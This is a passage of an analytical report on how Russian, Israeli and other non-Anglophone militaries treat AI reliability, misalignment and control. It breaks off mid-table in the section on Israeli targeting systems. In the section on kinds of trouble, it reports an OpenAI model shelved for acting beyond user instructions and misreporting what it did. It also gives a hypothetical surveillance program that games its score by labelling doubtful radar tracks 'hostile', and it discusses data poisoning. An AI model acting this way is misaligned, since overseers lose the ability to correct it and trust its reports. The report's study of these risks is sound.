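# How middle-power and non-Anglophone militaries think about AI risk and reliability

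## What counts as AI risk, and where militaries write about it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software armed forces use for tasks that once needed human perception or judgment, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph or planning a supply route. Some of it is built into autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Much of it is used in headquarters, where decision-support systems analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a person who decides. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, also lists logistics, training and simulation among the uses.

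All of these systems can go wrong, and the English-language debate about how they go wrong draws heavily on American and British documents. This report covers what armed forces, defence ministries and military scholars have written about these failures in Russia, Israel, India, Turkey, Azerbaijan and the Arab states of the Gulf, and more briefly in Pakistan, Indonesia, Iran, South Korea and Singapore.

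"Middle-power and non-Anglophone" is a loose label for this group. A middle power is a state with regional weight but without the global reach of the United States or China. Russia, with a permanent seat on the Security Council and one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, hardly fits, and Azerbaijan is small even by regional standards. India writes its doctrine in English. "Military" is a loose term too. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that some countries give their armed forces policing, border control and disaster relief, while others limit them to combat, so a text on border surveillance may come from the army in one country and the interior ministry in another.

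### Five kinds of trouble

Governments have not settled on a vocabulary for AI risk. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that many of the diplomatic conversations of 2025 were still about agreeing on terms and identifying concerns. In this report, reliability means how consistently a system does what it was built to do under the conditions it was built for, and robustness means how well it keeps working when conditions change or an enemy interferes. A camera that tells tanks from tractors on a test range in summer is reliable, but it needs robustness to do the same in snow or when the tank is under a net.

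Technical failure is a malfunction, a design flaw or a wrong output, such as misidentifying a target. *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, an article from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), gives two examples from UNIDIR. A system may respond unpredictably to a situation missing from its training data, and a biased system may mistake civilians for combatants.

Hostile interference is jamming, hacking, deception or data poisoning by an opponent. Jamming satellite navigation can send an attack drone off course within seconds. Data poisoning works more slowly. The opponent adds mislabelled pictures to a classifier's training data so that, months later, the software mistakes a missile launcher with a certain marking for a lorry.

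Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, an air-defence officer whose job is to catch the software's errors might see the word "hostile" beside a radar track and approve an interception, although a second screen shows the aircraft on a civilian flight path. This can happen even when the software's error rate is what its makers promised.

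A system is misaligned when it competently pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Suppose an air force scores a surveillance program on the share of radar tracks it resolves within a minute. Without any malfunction or enemy interference, the program learns in training that labelling doubtful tracks "hostile" resolves them fastest and raises its score.

In a current example from civilian AI, the American company OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release, after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relayed the news from the *Wall Street Journal*. The tests showed that the model could act beyond a user's instructions and then fail to give an accurate account of what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves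 new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision, and Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company's phrase for the shortfall in safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described the model as a major expected advance, especially in handling tasks without human assistance. The press reports do not establish why the model behaved this way, but skilled action outside the instructions fits the definition of misalignment. The inaccurate accounts made the problem worse, because a user who checked the work by reading the model's own report would have learned little.

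Loss of control is when people can no longer correct, stop or redirect a system in time. UN disarmament officials have warned that algorithms could escalate a crisis before anyone can intervene, in what they and UNRIC call "flash wars". A simpler example is a group of armed drones that has lost its radio link and cannot receive an order to turn back. The drones may still be doing what their operators wanted an hour earlier, so loss of control does not require misalignment. Misalignment can also be caught before control is lost, as when OpenAI found the misaligned behaviour in tests and held the model back.

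A single incident can involve several of these causes. For example, an opponent parks inflatable launchers in a field, the classifier marks them as real, and a tired officer approves the strike. Separating the causes is still useful because they have different remedies. More varied test data will reduce technical failures but won't help with an officer who approves everything. Encrypting a data link keeps an enemy out of it but doesn't fix a badly chosen scoring rule.

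### Why a reliability figure means little alone

People often state a system's reliability as a single percentage, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers counted and what share of the test objects were real targets.

Suppose a drone's camera passes over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The classifier, the program that sorts the objects, is right 95% of the time both on targets and on other objects. It flags 95 targets and misses five. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 other objects, which is 495. The operator therefore receives 590 alarms, of which only 95, about 16%, are correct.

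In general, let *p* be the share of real targets among all objects, *s* the share of targets that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of non-targets that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is then *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *s* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.05, the result depends on how rare targets are:

| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
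|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The classifier is the same in every row. A manufacturer who tests it on a range where half the objects are targets can truthfully report that 95% of its alarms are correct, but most of its alarms will be wrong when a brigade uses it in a city, where targets are rare. Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. If only 100 of 10,000 objects are targets, a program that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

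Human checking can remove many of the false alarms. If a reviewer keeps all 95 correct alarms out of the 590 and rejects nine in ten of the false ones, about 50 false alarms remain, and roughly two-thirds of what the reviewer passes on is correct. A reviewer with a strong automation bias, who rejects only one in ten false alarms, leaves about 445 of them, and the share of correct alarms rises only to 18%. Knowing that a human approves every target is therefore of little use without some idea of how often that human refuses. The calculation also treats both 95% figures as fixed, although smoke, snow or a good decoy could lower them.

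### Kinds of source and what each can prove

Military doctrine is an armed force's official statement of how it intends to fight and organise, as distinct from the opinions of its officers or scholars. An idea that appears in doctrine has the institution's approval, but units may not train by it, and doctrine can lag years behind equipment.

Officers have more room to argue in service journals, the periodicals that armed forces and their academies publish for their own members. A single article shows that one officer holds a view and that an editor was willing to publish it. Several articles by different writers are evidence of a debate, but not of policy. Where a ministry controls the journal, the published views may be narrower than the range of views officers hold.

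Academics can compare countries and explain their methods, and some interview officials. Many rely on public material, so their work has the same gaps. A foreign scholar writing in English may also describe a country's debate in terms its officers never used, such as "alignment".

Diplomatic papers are good evidence of a government's official position because they commit it in public. They include the working papers that states submit to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. Related non-binding texts include those of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI and the US-led Political Declaration of 2023. States write diplomatic papers for other governments, often with a future rule in mind. Bruun and colleagues trace seemingly technical disputes over the definition of an autonomous weapon to each state's interest in which weapons a new instrument would cover. A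 worry in a diplomatic paper may be sincere or a bargaining position, and its inclusion does not show that the armed forces share it.

Company material is useful for learning what is on sale and which assurances buyers want to hear. It is poor evidence of performance, because the manufacturer picks the test and can pick whichever row of the table above makes its product look good.

Secrecy affects all of these sources. Armed forces classify test results, error rates and rules of engagement, and they have good reason to hide any weakness an opponent could use. An army that worries a great deal about jamming may publish less about it than one that has only begun to consider the problem.

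Translation causes errors that are harder to notice. Russian *bezopasnost'* and Turkish *güvenlik* each mean both "safety" and "security", so a translator can turn a passage about preventing accidents into one about keeping enemies out. Russian *kontrol'* often means checking or monitoring, while *upravlenie* covers steering and command, but a translator may use "control" for either. The technical sense of "misalignment" is recent even in English, so a search for its dictionary equivalent will miss an author who describes the same worry as a machine exceeding its task.

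All this weakens arguments from silence. A missing topic is evidence of indifference only to the extent that a worried author would have mentioned it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an armed force worried about misalignment has a 30% chance of mentioning it in a given paper, and an unworried one has a 2% chance. The unworried force is then 1.4 times (0.98/0.70) as likely as the worried one to leave it out. A reader who began at even odds should become only about 58% confident that a force which omits the topic is unworried. If worried forces mentioned it 90% of the time, the ratio would be 9.8 and the reader could be about 91% confident. The strength of a claim that a country ignores a risk therefore depends on which texts someone searched, in what language and for which words, and on whether those texts would normally cover the topic.

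### The UN survey of 2025

The closest thing to a common questionnaire is the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (A/80/78), dated 5 June 2025. The General Assembly requested the report in resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which has the same title and covers AI in weapons and in systems that support military operations, but not civilian AI.

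On 12 February 2025, the UN disarmament office asked all member and observer states for their views on the opportunities and challenges that military AI poses to international peace and security, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". Replies that arrived by 11 April went into an annex, so governments had a little over eight weeks. The wording of the request limits what we can infer from omissions. Governments that left out autonomous weapons were following the instructions. Governments also had little reason to discuss the behaviour of commercial language models, although concern about civilian generative AI in conflicts does appear in the summary.

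The summary of the replies contains two lists of concerns, one general and one technological. Set against the five kinds of trouble, the closest entries are these:

| Kind of trouble | Closest wording in the summary |
|---|---|
| Technical failure | "Technical failure and malfunction"; "Design flaws"; "Target selection errors" |
| Hostile interference | "Vulnerability to cyberattacks and data poisoning" |
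| Automation bias | "Excessive trust by humans in AI applications"; "Automation bias, resulting from insufficiently trained human operators" |
| Misalignment | "Unintended behaviour, diverging from design parameters" |
| Loss of control | "Increasing autonomy and loss of human control" |

Technical failure, hostile interference and automation bias appear in the summary almost under those names, but misalignment does not. Behaviour that diverges from design parameters could be misalignment, but it could equally be an ordinary fault. A misaligned system may also stay within every parameter its designers wrote down, as the surveillance program with its hasty "hostile" labels does. "Loss of human control" is also ambiguous. Human control is the ability of people to direct, limit and stop a system. They can lose it by choice, when a commander hands a decision to a machine, or against their will,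 when the machine no longer responds. The summary uses the phrase alongside increasing autonomy and the use of force, which suggests the first meaning but doesn't rule out the second.

The lists also include faster decision-making, misuse, poor testing, dependence on outside suppliers and a widening technological gap between states. States named reliability, with safety and robustness, among the advantages of AI. They also named reliability among the principles that should govern AI, as a way "to prevent unintended consequences and malfunctions".

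The summary does not identify which government raised which point. It uses phrases such as "several States" or "it was noted" and gives no counts, so a concern raised by one delegation may appear beside one shared by twenty. Countries' own positions are in the annex, but some of that text is translated, since the cover page lists Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish as original languages besides English.

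Thirty-one states appear in the annex, about one in six UN members. Eight belong to the group under study (Russia, Israel, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Iran, South Korea and Singapore). Nine are in the European Union (Austria, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Spain) and five are Latin American (Argentina, Chile, El Salvador, Mexico and Peru). The others are Britain, China, Egypt, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland and Ukraine. The United States is absent, and Egypt is the only Arab state.

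Turkey, Azerbaijan and the Gulf Arab states are also missing from the annex. Turkey probably submitted its views late. The disarmament office keeps all submissions, including late ones, in an online library, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The library holds an undated paper from Türkiye, *Submission of views on the Opportunities and Challenges*, so Turkey's absence from the annex does not mean it had nothing to contribute. Armenia, Azerbaijan's neighbour and wartime opponent, also has a paper in the library but not in the annex.

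Searches for late papers turn up none from Azerbaijan, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. Searches can miss files, so this is weaker evidence than a complete list of the library's contents. Azerbaijan did mention AI in a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where it presented its national AI strategy for 2025–2028 as a programme for research, technology and infrastructure. For Azerbaijan and the Gulf governments, evidence about military risk has to come mainly from sources such as ministers' speeches, arms purchases and arms suppliers' publicity.

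## Russia: reliability as an engineering task, not an international standard

Russia answered the UN's 2025 survey with an eight-page paper, available in an unofficial English translation. Russia lists "increased reliability and fault tolerance" first among ways to control weapons with AI, but directly after the list it rejects "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" as terms for the international discussion.

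Most of the methods on the list apply before launch. Armed forces can test a weapon in a real operating environment, inspect its parts during production, and allow only people who have mastered the procedures to operate it. They can also set limits in advance on a mission's target types, duration, area and scale of use. Only "timely intervention and deactivation" applies after launch. A separate list of ways to reduce risk adds protection against unauthorised access and continuous monitoring by an operator who can end a mission in an emergency.

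Inspecting parts looks out of place under the heading of human control. It is probably there because the Russian word *kontrol'* ordinarily includes inspection, such as an engineer checking circuit boards. *Military Artificial Intelligence*, a set of Russian-language slides from April 2026 by Kozyulin, a researcher at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, uses the same word for human control.

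Limits on area and target can improve reliability. The classifier described earlier gave mostly false alarms where targets were rare and mostly correct ones where they were common. A commander can get much of that improvement without changing the software by confining a drone to a trench line and keeping it away from the nearby town. Fault tolerance is a more doubtful means of control. A fault-tolerant system keeps working after one of its parts fails, and that includes a drone that keeps searching for targets after its radio has failed and nobody can recall it.

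### A requirement at home, an unwelcome term in Geneva

An engineering requirement and an international standard differ in who sets the reliability threshold. A defence ministry that orders a drone can require it to find nine out of ten tanks, test it in secret, and lower the figure if troops need drones quickly. If governments agreed on a standard, they would have to agree on how to measure reliability, and other states could ask Russia for its results. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of human control, including "means other than direct control". It sees no need for new law and holds that the terms it rejects "have no general relation to law" and only politicise the debate.

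This reasoning is partly right. A reliability figure depends on the test conditions, and a treaty that required "reliable" weapons without fixing those conditions would let every government declare itself compliant. Four years earlier, the Russian engineer Burenok (2021) made a similar complaint in *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs*, a Russian-language article in the journal of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. He dismissed the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as a declaration of good intentions without any mechanism for carrying them out. Citing a Russian news site, he listed four of the five principles the Pentagon had adopted and omitted reliability.

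The legal claim is harder to defend. IHL obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions, and nobody can judge whether a commander did so without knowing how the weapon tends to behave. Russia's own rule makes the official who assigns the mission responsible for the result and requires that official to have "adequate knowledge and skills" about how the system works. No official can have adequate knowledge of a weapon whose behaviour is unpredictable. Investigators cannot tell whether the official's order or a machine error caused the result unless the machine keeps a record, which is roughly what "traceability" means.

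Russia also maintains that weapons with AI can make fewer errors than human operators and so spare civilians. It makes this claim about reliability in a diplomatic paper while asking other governments to keep the subject out of diplomacy.

Of the five kinds of trouble, the paper gives technical failure the most space. It covers hostile interference as unauthorised access and does not mention jamming. It does not mention automation bias either, although operator training might reduce it. Russia treats the human as a source of error, and lists the operator's mental and physical state and even "moral, religious, ethical attitudes" among the causes of harm that machines could reduce. Nothing in the paper corresponds to misalignment. Russia does provide for loss of control, since it wants every control system to allow "partial or complete deactivation" by either a human operator or an "upper-level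 control system", which could allow one piece of software to supervise another.

### The 2022 Concept and the law around it

Russia cites a "Concept", adopted in 2022, on how its armed forces are to develop and use weapons with AI as evidence that it takes these matters seriously at home. Judging by its title, the Concept would be the closest thing Russia has to doctrine on the subject, but the submission gives only its title and year.

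*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025, *Journal on Baltic Security*), which compares Russian and Chinese military writing, attributes the Concept to the Ministry of Defence but cites a 2023 work by Shakirov, not the document itself. It is unclear whether the ministry has published the text. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the Concept sets test thresholds, requires a person to approve attacks or merely lists procurement priorities.

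Colonel of Justice E. A. Glukhov, a military lawyer writing that same year, knew of no such rules. His article on the legal regulation of military AI appeared in the August 2022 issue of *Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought), the journal of the Russian General Staff. An English translation appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) by CNA, an American defence research organisation. Glukhov called for work on a concept for military AI to begin "today". Either the ministry adopted its Concept after he wrote the article, or he could not point his readers to it.

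Glukhov's account of Russian law is also hard to reconcile with the later diplomatic paper, in which Russia states that its legislation "fully provides for" the eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons that CCW states approved in 2019. Glukhov found that Russia regulated military AI "extremely weakly", above all in laws open to the public, and that neither Russian nor international law required a person to take part when a robot kills. Under the Russian constitution, nobody is liable for an act that was not an offence when committed, so Glukhov concluded that if no rule governs the use of an AI weapon, nobody can be punished for the result.

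The law may have changed between 2022 and 2025, and the Concept may have filled the gap in a form that only officers can read. The public part of the law has done little to fill it. A draft AI law that the government released for discussion in March 2026 exempts defence and security uses, according to Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

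### What officers and engineers write

Russian military authors discuss AI failure more freely than the diplomats do. Much of Vasily Burenok's writing is about how to build AI and what might go wrong with it. He is a reserve major general who used to run a Ministry of Defence research institute on weapons development. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021), an English review of one of his articles, calls him an important Russian military thinker. The newest of the four texts below is *Methodology for assessing risks of artificial intelligence technologies application* (2025), by Nikolaev and Abramov, who teach at the Military University of Radio Electronics.

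| Author and date | Where it appeared | Argument | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burenok, April 2021 | *Voennaya Mysl* | AI differs from automation because it learns and adapts, and a system that rewrites its own algorithms may have unforeseen consequences | Responsibility on the part of those who create such systems |
| Burenok, later in 2021 | Journal of the rocket and artillery academy | Eight legal and social problems stand in the way of lawful use | An international agreement and national rules that make technical safeguards compulsory |
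| Glukhov, August 2022 | *Voennaya Mysl* | Technology has outrun the law, so nobody knows who answers for a robot's actions | Legislation on permitted uses, liability and the operator's rights |
| Nikolaev and Abramov, 2025 | *Voprosy oboronnoi tekhniki* (Questions of Defence Technology) | Risk in headquarters analysis depends on how the parts of an AI system affect one another | A set of risk indicators and a procedure for calculating them |

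Four articles are too few to show how common these worries are, or that some other worry is missing from a journal as large as *Voennaya Mysl*.

Hostile interference is prominent in the second article. Burenok wants guaranteed protection against hackers who might plant malicious code. He reports that some specialists think a sufficiently strong AI, by which he means one close to the human mind, could repel such attacks by itself. He answers that there is no convincing evidence for this, because no such AI exists. He also worries about its "mental stability" (*psikhicheskaya ustoichivost'*), and asks whether electronic warfare, electromagnetic radiation or the shock of explosions could drive it to something like madness. The wording is fanciful, but *ustoichivost'* is also the ordinary Russian term for robustness in machine learning, and it is reasonable to ask how a system behaves under jamming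 and damage.

Other contributors to *Voennaya Mysl* treat interference mainly as an opportunity. In a June 2022 article in the same CNA collection, Lieutenant General Serzhantov and his co-authors argue that a state that leads in technology builds a complex command system, and that greater complexity creates more weak points to attack. An article on defence against drones recommends first jamming their control links and satellite navigation, then shooting down whatever gets through.

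Glukhov warns against automation bias, in which the human is reduced to a creature that presses whatever button the AI recommends, "the role of Pavlov's dog, but only with a weapon". He proposes that the law define when an operator may reject the machine's recommendation without being punished. An officer who wrongly overrules the software has to explain himself, while one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the software. Training alone would not change that incentive. Burenok describes a slower problem, in which soldiers stop improving their professional knowledge because they expect AI to solve most tasks for them. Such soldiers would be poor judges of the machine's output even if the law protected them.

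The passages closest to misalignment concern systems that change themselves. Burenok calls this the problem of "bad upbringing" and asks what could keep an AI's self-improvement within acceptable limits. In his April article, he writes that designers who let a system alter its own algorithms are taking "a very risky path" (Fink's translation). Glukhov observes that an operator of an AI robot sets only the final goal and leaves the steps to the machine. A badly chosen goal could do harm there, as with the surveillance program that earned its score by labelling doubtful tracks "hostile", but Glukhov instead discusses who pays for the damage. Neither author describes a system that pursues the wrong goal without first rewriting itself.

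Both men see a loss-of-control problem, though Burenok's article does not use the Russian phrase for it, *poterya kontrolya*. Burenok doubts that commanders should answer for an AI's crimes, because a commander cannot *kontrolirovat'* the system, especially a strong one. The verb could mean either "supervise" or "steer" here. Glukhov argues that a developer cannot answer for a program that has since modified itself, and that an operator cannot fully control a system whose rules of behaviour he does not know. Three to four years later, Russia told the UN that responsibility rests with the official who orders the weapon's use, but it did not address either man's doubts.

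Kozyulin describes loss of control as something that happens to governments. One heading in his slides is "strategic *tseitnot*", the chess term for running out of time, which he pairs with the outsourcing of command, intelligence and surveillance to machines. He compares this with the approach to the First World War, when general staffs had committed themselves to railways, telegraphs and mobilisation plans. Such a crisis could happen even if every machine worked as designed. Another heading is "meaningful human control", a phrase that Russia's submission rejects.

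The vocabulary of reliability is most common among engineers. Nikolaev and Abramov cite Russian textbooks on software reliability (*nadezhnost'*) alongside an American paper on the reliability of AI and a European Union report on "robustness and explainability". Explainability is one of the terms that Russian diplomats call irrelevant to law, yet teachers at a Russian military university consult foreign work on it to measure risk in military headquarters. *Ensuring Reliability in the Life Cycle of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Mikheev, Prokofiev and colleagues, 2023), from a civilian university in Penza, addresses reliability in systems whose failure would be serious. *Genesis of Risks of Artificial Intelligence and Their Implementation in Autonomous Systems* (Prokofiev, 2025) examines how risks arise in autonomous systems. Its English reference list includes two open letters from the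 Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Western writing on those dangers has therefore reached Russian reliability engineers, at least outside the armed forces.

The Russian discussion of "trusted AI" (*doverennyi II*) is separate from the military one about reliability. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Avetisyan, 2023), a talk by the director of a civilian institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, shows that Russian computer scientists use the term. A search for it turns up no Russian military journal, but one search is weak evidence. Bondar reports that government policy associates the term with domestic infrastructure, data kept inside Russia and state certification involving the security services. Trust in this sense concerns who made and inspected a system, so a certified Russian classifier could still mistake tractors for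 tanks. Russia falls short even on domestic origin, because American companies made 57% of the processors among the 705 AI-related components that Bondar counted from Russian unmanned systems.

### What foreign scholars found, and where they looked

Puranen and Kukkola made the widest survey of Russian military texts. They searched a database of Russian military periodicals from January 2014 to October 2024, grouped the references to AI by theme, and found seven assumptions that Russian authors share. The first six are that AI will "intellectualise" command, put robots on the battlefield, offer a cheap way to counter stronger opponents, help win information superiority, change the quality of military power, and affect nuclear deterrence. The seventh is that a great power needs its own AI to remain sovereign.

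None of the seven is about AI failing. In a short passage on risk, they note that Russian scholars have pointed to normative and ethical dangers since the early 2020s, and they cite two articles. One, by Galkin and Stepanov, is about the *bezopasnost'* (security or safety) of AI in military systems and appeared in the same April 2021 issue of *Voennaya Mysl* as Burenok's warning. The other, by Durnev, Guseva and Kladukhin, is about the need to assess the risks of AI and appeared in the rocket and artillery academy's journal in 2023.

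The small share of risk in Puranen and Kukkola's findings is weaker evidence of Russian indifference than it might seem. They asked how Russian authors expect AI to change warfare, and a method that distils widely shared assumptions will miss a minority who write about malfunctions. They found that Russian writers, compared with Chinese ones, give AI a supporting role in command and see it more as a threat than an opportunity. Much of that threat is the prospect of falling behind the United States. Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Russian journal *Armament and Economics*, that AI cannot replace human intellect, which has a moral and ethical side. Puranen and Kukkola nonetheless cite them among those who consider military AI essential despite the risk of an arms race.

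Puranen and Kukkola cite Western authors, including Katarzyna Zysk, a scholar of Russian strategy, for the view that Russia sees AI as an asymmetric response, a way to offset Western strength without matching it weapon for weapon. They add that Russian authors seldom describe it that way. Anna Nadibaidze covers Russia's domestic debate about autonomous weapons in a short chapter of *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), written for an American think tank. Puranen and Kukkola rely on her for the point that the automated command systems Russia inherited from Soviet practice follow fixed rules and do not learn. Engineers can test such systems against their rules, but this method doesn't work for a learning system because it has no complete list of rules.

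Samuel Bendett, an analyst at CNA, works largely from Russian public statements and news. The material presented at CNAS's 2020 event *Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* was "extrapolated from the Russian language media", and it included Russia's vast territory, harsh climate and shrinking population among the ministry's reasons for wanting autonomy. In *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West*, Bendett cautions that it is often hard to tell whether the ministry has actually used AI-enabled weapons, even in Ukraine. Official statements are obviously biased towards reassurance. According to Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use*, they stress AI as an aid that analyses data "for the final human input". That emphasis may reflect either actual practice or public relations.

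### Jamming and the drone without a radio

The war in Ukraine has given Russia a strong practical reason to want weapons that need no operator. Both sides jam the radio links that carry an operator's commands and the satellite signals that tell a drone where it is. A drone that navigates by camera and picks its own target can work without either. Bondar says electronic warfare, disrupted satellite navigation and heavy losses are pushing Russia beyond remote control. Her sources include official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

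Bondar's most important case is the V2U, an attack drone. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found no components for communicating with an operator, but did find enough computing power to run AI software on board. The drones flew under jamming, chose targets and appeared to coordinate in groups using visual markings. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless, but a technician can check whether a drone lacks a radio. The casualties are harder to interpret, because a misidentified target, a badly drawn search area or indifference to civilians could each explain them.

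If the Ukrainian findings are right, an operator cannot continuously monitor the V2U or deactivate it in flight, so it fails the test that Russia set out for the UN. Operators could then control it only through limits set before launch, such as those on target type, flight time and area. Kozyulin lists limited radio communication and electronic warfare among the obstacles to a ban on autonomous weapons, yet later concludes that operators must be able to stop a mission in an emergency. Those two conditions make autonomy attractive, but they are also where an emergency stop is least likely to work.

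Puranen and Kukkola, whose sources end in October 2024, describe AI as still mostly an "emerging and imaginary element" of the war. They also report Russian estimates that autonomous combat robots would take 10 to 15 years to develop. Bondar's later evidence from wreckage suggests that at least one narrow kind of autonomy arrived much sooner. Journal authors were thinking about adaptive robots that could replace soldiers across many tasks, whereas drone makers can test a simple targeting program in combat within weeks.

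Company claims about AI have held up less well. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone maker, advertised AI assistance for the operators of its large Orion drone and promoted plans for swarms. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot Orions down, and specialists who examined the wreckage found little of the computing hardware that onboard AI would need. This was a failure to deliver AI, so it is little evidence of how AI performs once delivered.

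The same company's Mushtra-E system deals with reliability more directly. It retrains the image-recognition software of military drones as conditions change, and it accepts data only from the user's own aircraft, which makes data poisoning harder. But frequent retraining makes earlier tests weaker evidence about the software currently in use, because each update produces a slightly different classifier. Glukhov raised the legal form of this problem in 2022, when he noted that a self-learning program will eventually differ from the one its developers wrote.

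There is little evidence of complaints from serving officers. Riddle's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army* describes problems that an officer would recognise: a lack of trust within the hierarchy, automated tools that do not work together, and paperwork that slows classified information. These problems concern the army's readiness to use AI, and none involves an AI-guided drone striking the wrong target. Wartime secrecy would discourage accounts of such a strike. In the journals, the worry about self-changing systems and the doubts about commanders' responsibility predate the full-scale invasion of February 2022, while texts on how to assess risk followed in 2023 and 2025. There are too few articles to attribute this change to the war with confidence.

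### Tactic or conviction

There is some evidence that Russia's official position is tactical. Russia wants the discussion to stay mainly in the CCW's expert group, where decisions require consensus and any participant can block a result. It calls the Western-organised summits on responsible military AI "destructive". It denies that reliability belongs in legal debate, yet defends its weapons on the grounds that they promise fewer errors. Glukhov's account of weak regulation, the exemption in the draft law and the V2U all suggest that Russia's diplomats are protecting a freedom that its armed forces are using. Citing other specialists, Burenok, a former head of a ministry institute, could write in 2021 that AI weapons required an international agreement, which Russia now says is unnecessary.

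There are also good reasons to think Russia means what it says. It held this position before the war. Kozyulin quotes a Russian paper from March 2019 that makes the same argument, in nearly the same words, about machines sparing civilians from human error. Burenok's contempt for principles without mechanisms shows that an engineer can distrust the Western vocabulary without direction from diplomats. Any competent weapons buyer would want the measures on Russia's list, because a drone that fails or can be hacked wastes money and loses battles. Russia has also offered to exchange information on how states apply the 2019 principles.

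These explanations are compatible, and the evidence fits a mixture of them. Russia has good reason to care whether its weapons work, so its interest in fault tolerance and testing is probably genuine. But an army's interest in reliability is strongest where failure harms the army itself. Russia is worse off when a drone misses a tank, but when one hits a farmer's lorry by mistake, the army loses only a cheap airframe it already meant to expend. Outside standards matter most for mistaken strikes on civilians, and Russia's refusal to discuss standards for these errors is the hardest to explain as a matter of engineering.

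## Israel: error rates and human approval in AI-assisted targeting

Some of the best evidence about Israel's AI-assisted targeting comes from intelligence officers, who have told journalists how often a targeting system called Lavender was wrong and how long they spent checking its output. They put its error rate at about 10%. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have published no error rate and deny that Lavender selects targets.

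Lavender scores people, and another system, Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel"), suggests buildings to attack. Both are decision-support systems. The army and its critics agree that a person approves each attack but disagree about what that person checks. The dispute began during the war in Gaza that followed 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240.

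### From surveillance data to an air strike

The journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, gave the fullest public description of the process. It draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call. All six had served in the war and had worked with AI that produced human targets. By their account, the steps in the first weeks were these:

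1. The army collected data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents through mass surveillance.
2. Data scientists trained Lavender on records of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. The software learned which characteristics these people shared.
3. Lavender gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to be a militant.
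4. Officers chose a threshold, and everyone above it became a potential target.
5. An officer reviewed each name. For a suspected junior militant, this mostly meant confirming that the person was a man, for example by voice.
6. Tracking software, including a program named "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when the person entered the family home.
7. Officers picked a bomb, usually an unguided one for junior militants, and compared the number of civilians likely to die with a permitted maximum.

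Aircraft then bombed the house. People chose the training data, the threshold and the bomb, but only the review of each name could establish whether that person was a militant.

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who studied Lavender from outside, identify its training method as positive-unlabelled learning. The trainers give the software data on some confirmed militants and on a large population whose status is unconfirmed, and it measures how closely each person resembles the confirmed militants. This suits a problem in which militants are known and civilians are merely assumed, but it leaves the trainers without confirmed civilians on whom to measure false alarms. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Emelie Andersin, a legal scholar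 at Leiden, instead describes ordinary supervised learning from labelled data. Both descriptions rely on press reports, so the method remains uncertain.

The IDF (2024) describes Habsora as a tool that combines separate datasets and suggests which physical sites an analyst should investigate for links to an armed group. The army first used it in an operation in 2021. In November 2023, seven current and former intelligence personnel told +972 Magazine, in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, that Habsora also recommended the private homes of suspected militants, and that each target file listed how many civilians an attack would probably kill. Under an order such as "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target whose file listed five or fewer probable civilian deaths.

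Speed was part of the appeal of AI-assisted targeting. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told an Israeli news site that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its AI-based targeting centre produced 100 a day in the 2021 operation.

### The rule and the practice

The army's explainer on the two systems dates from June 2024, and the army last updated it in October 2026. It differs from the officers' account at almost every stage:

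| Stage | Abraham's sources, on the first weeks of the war | IDF |
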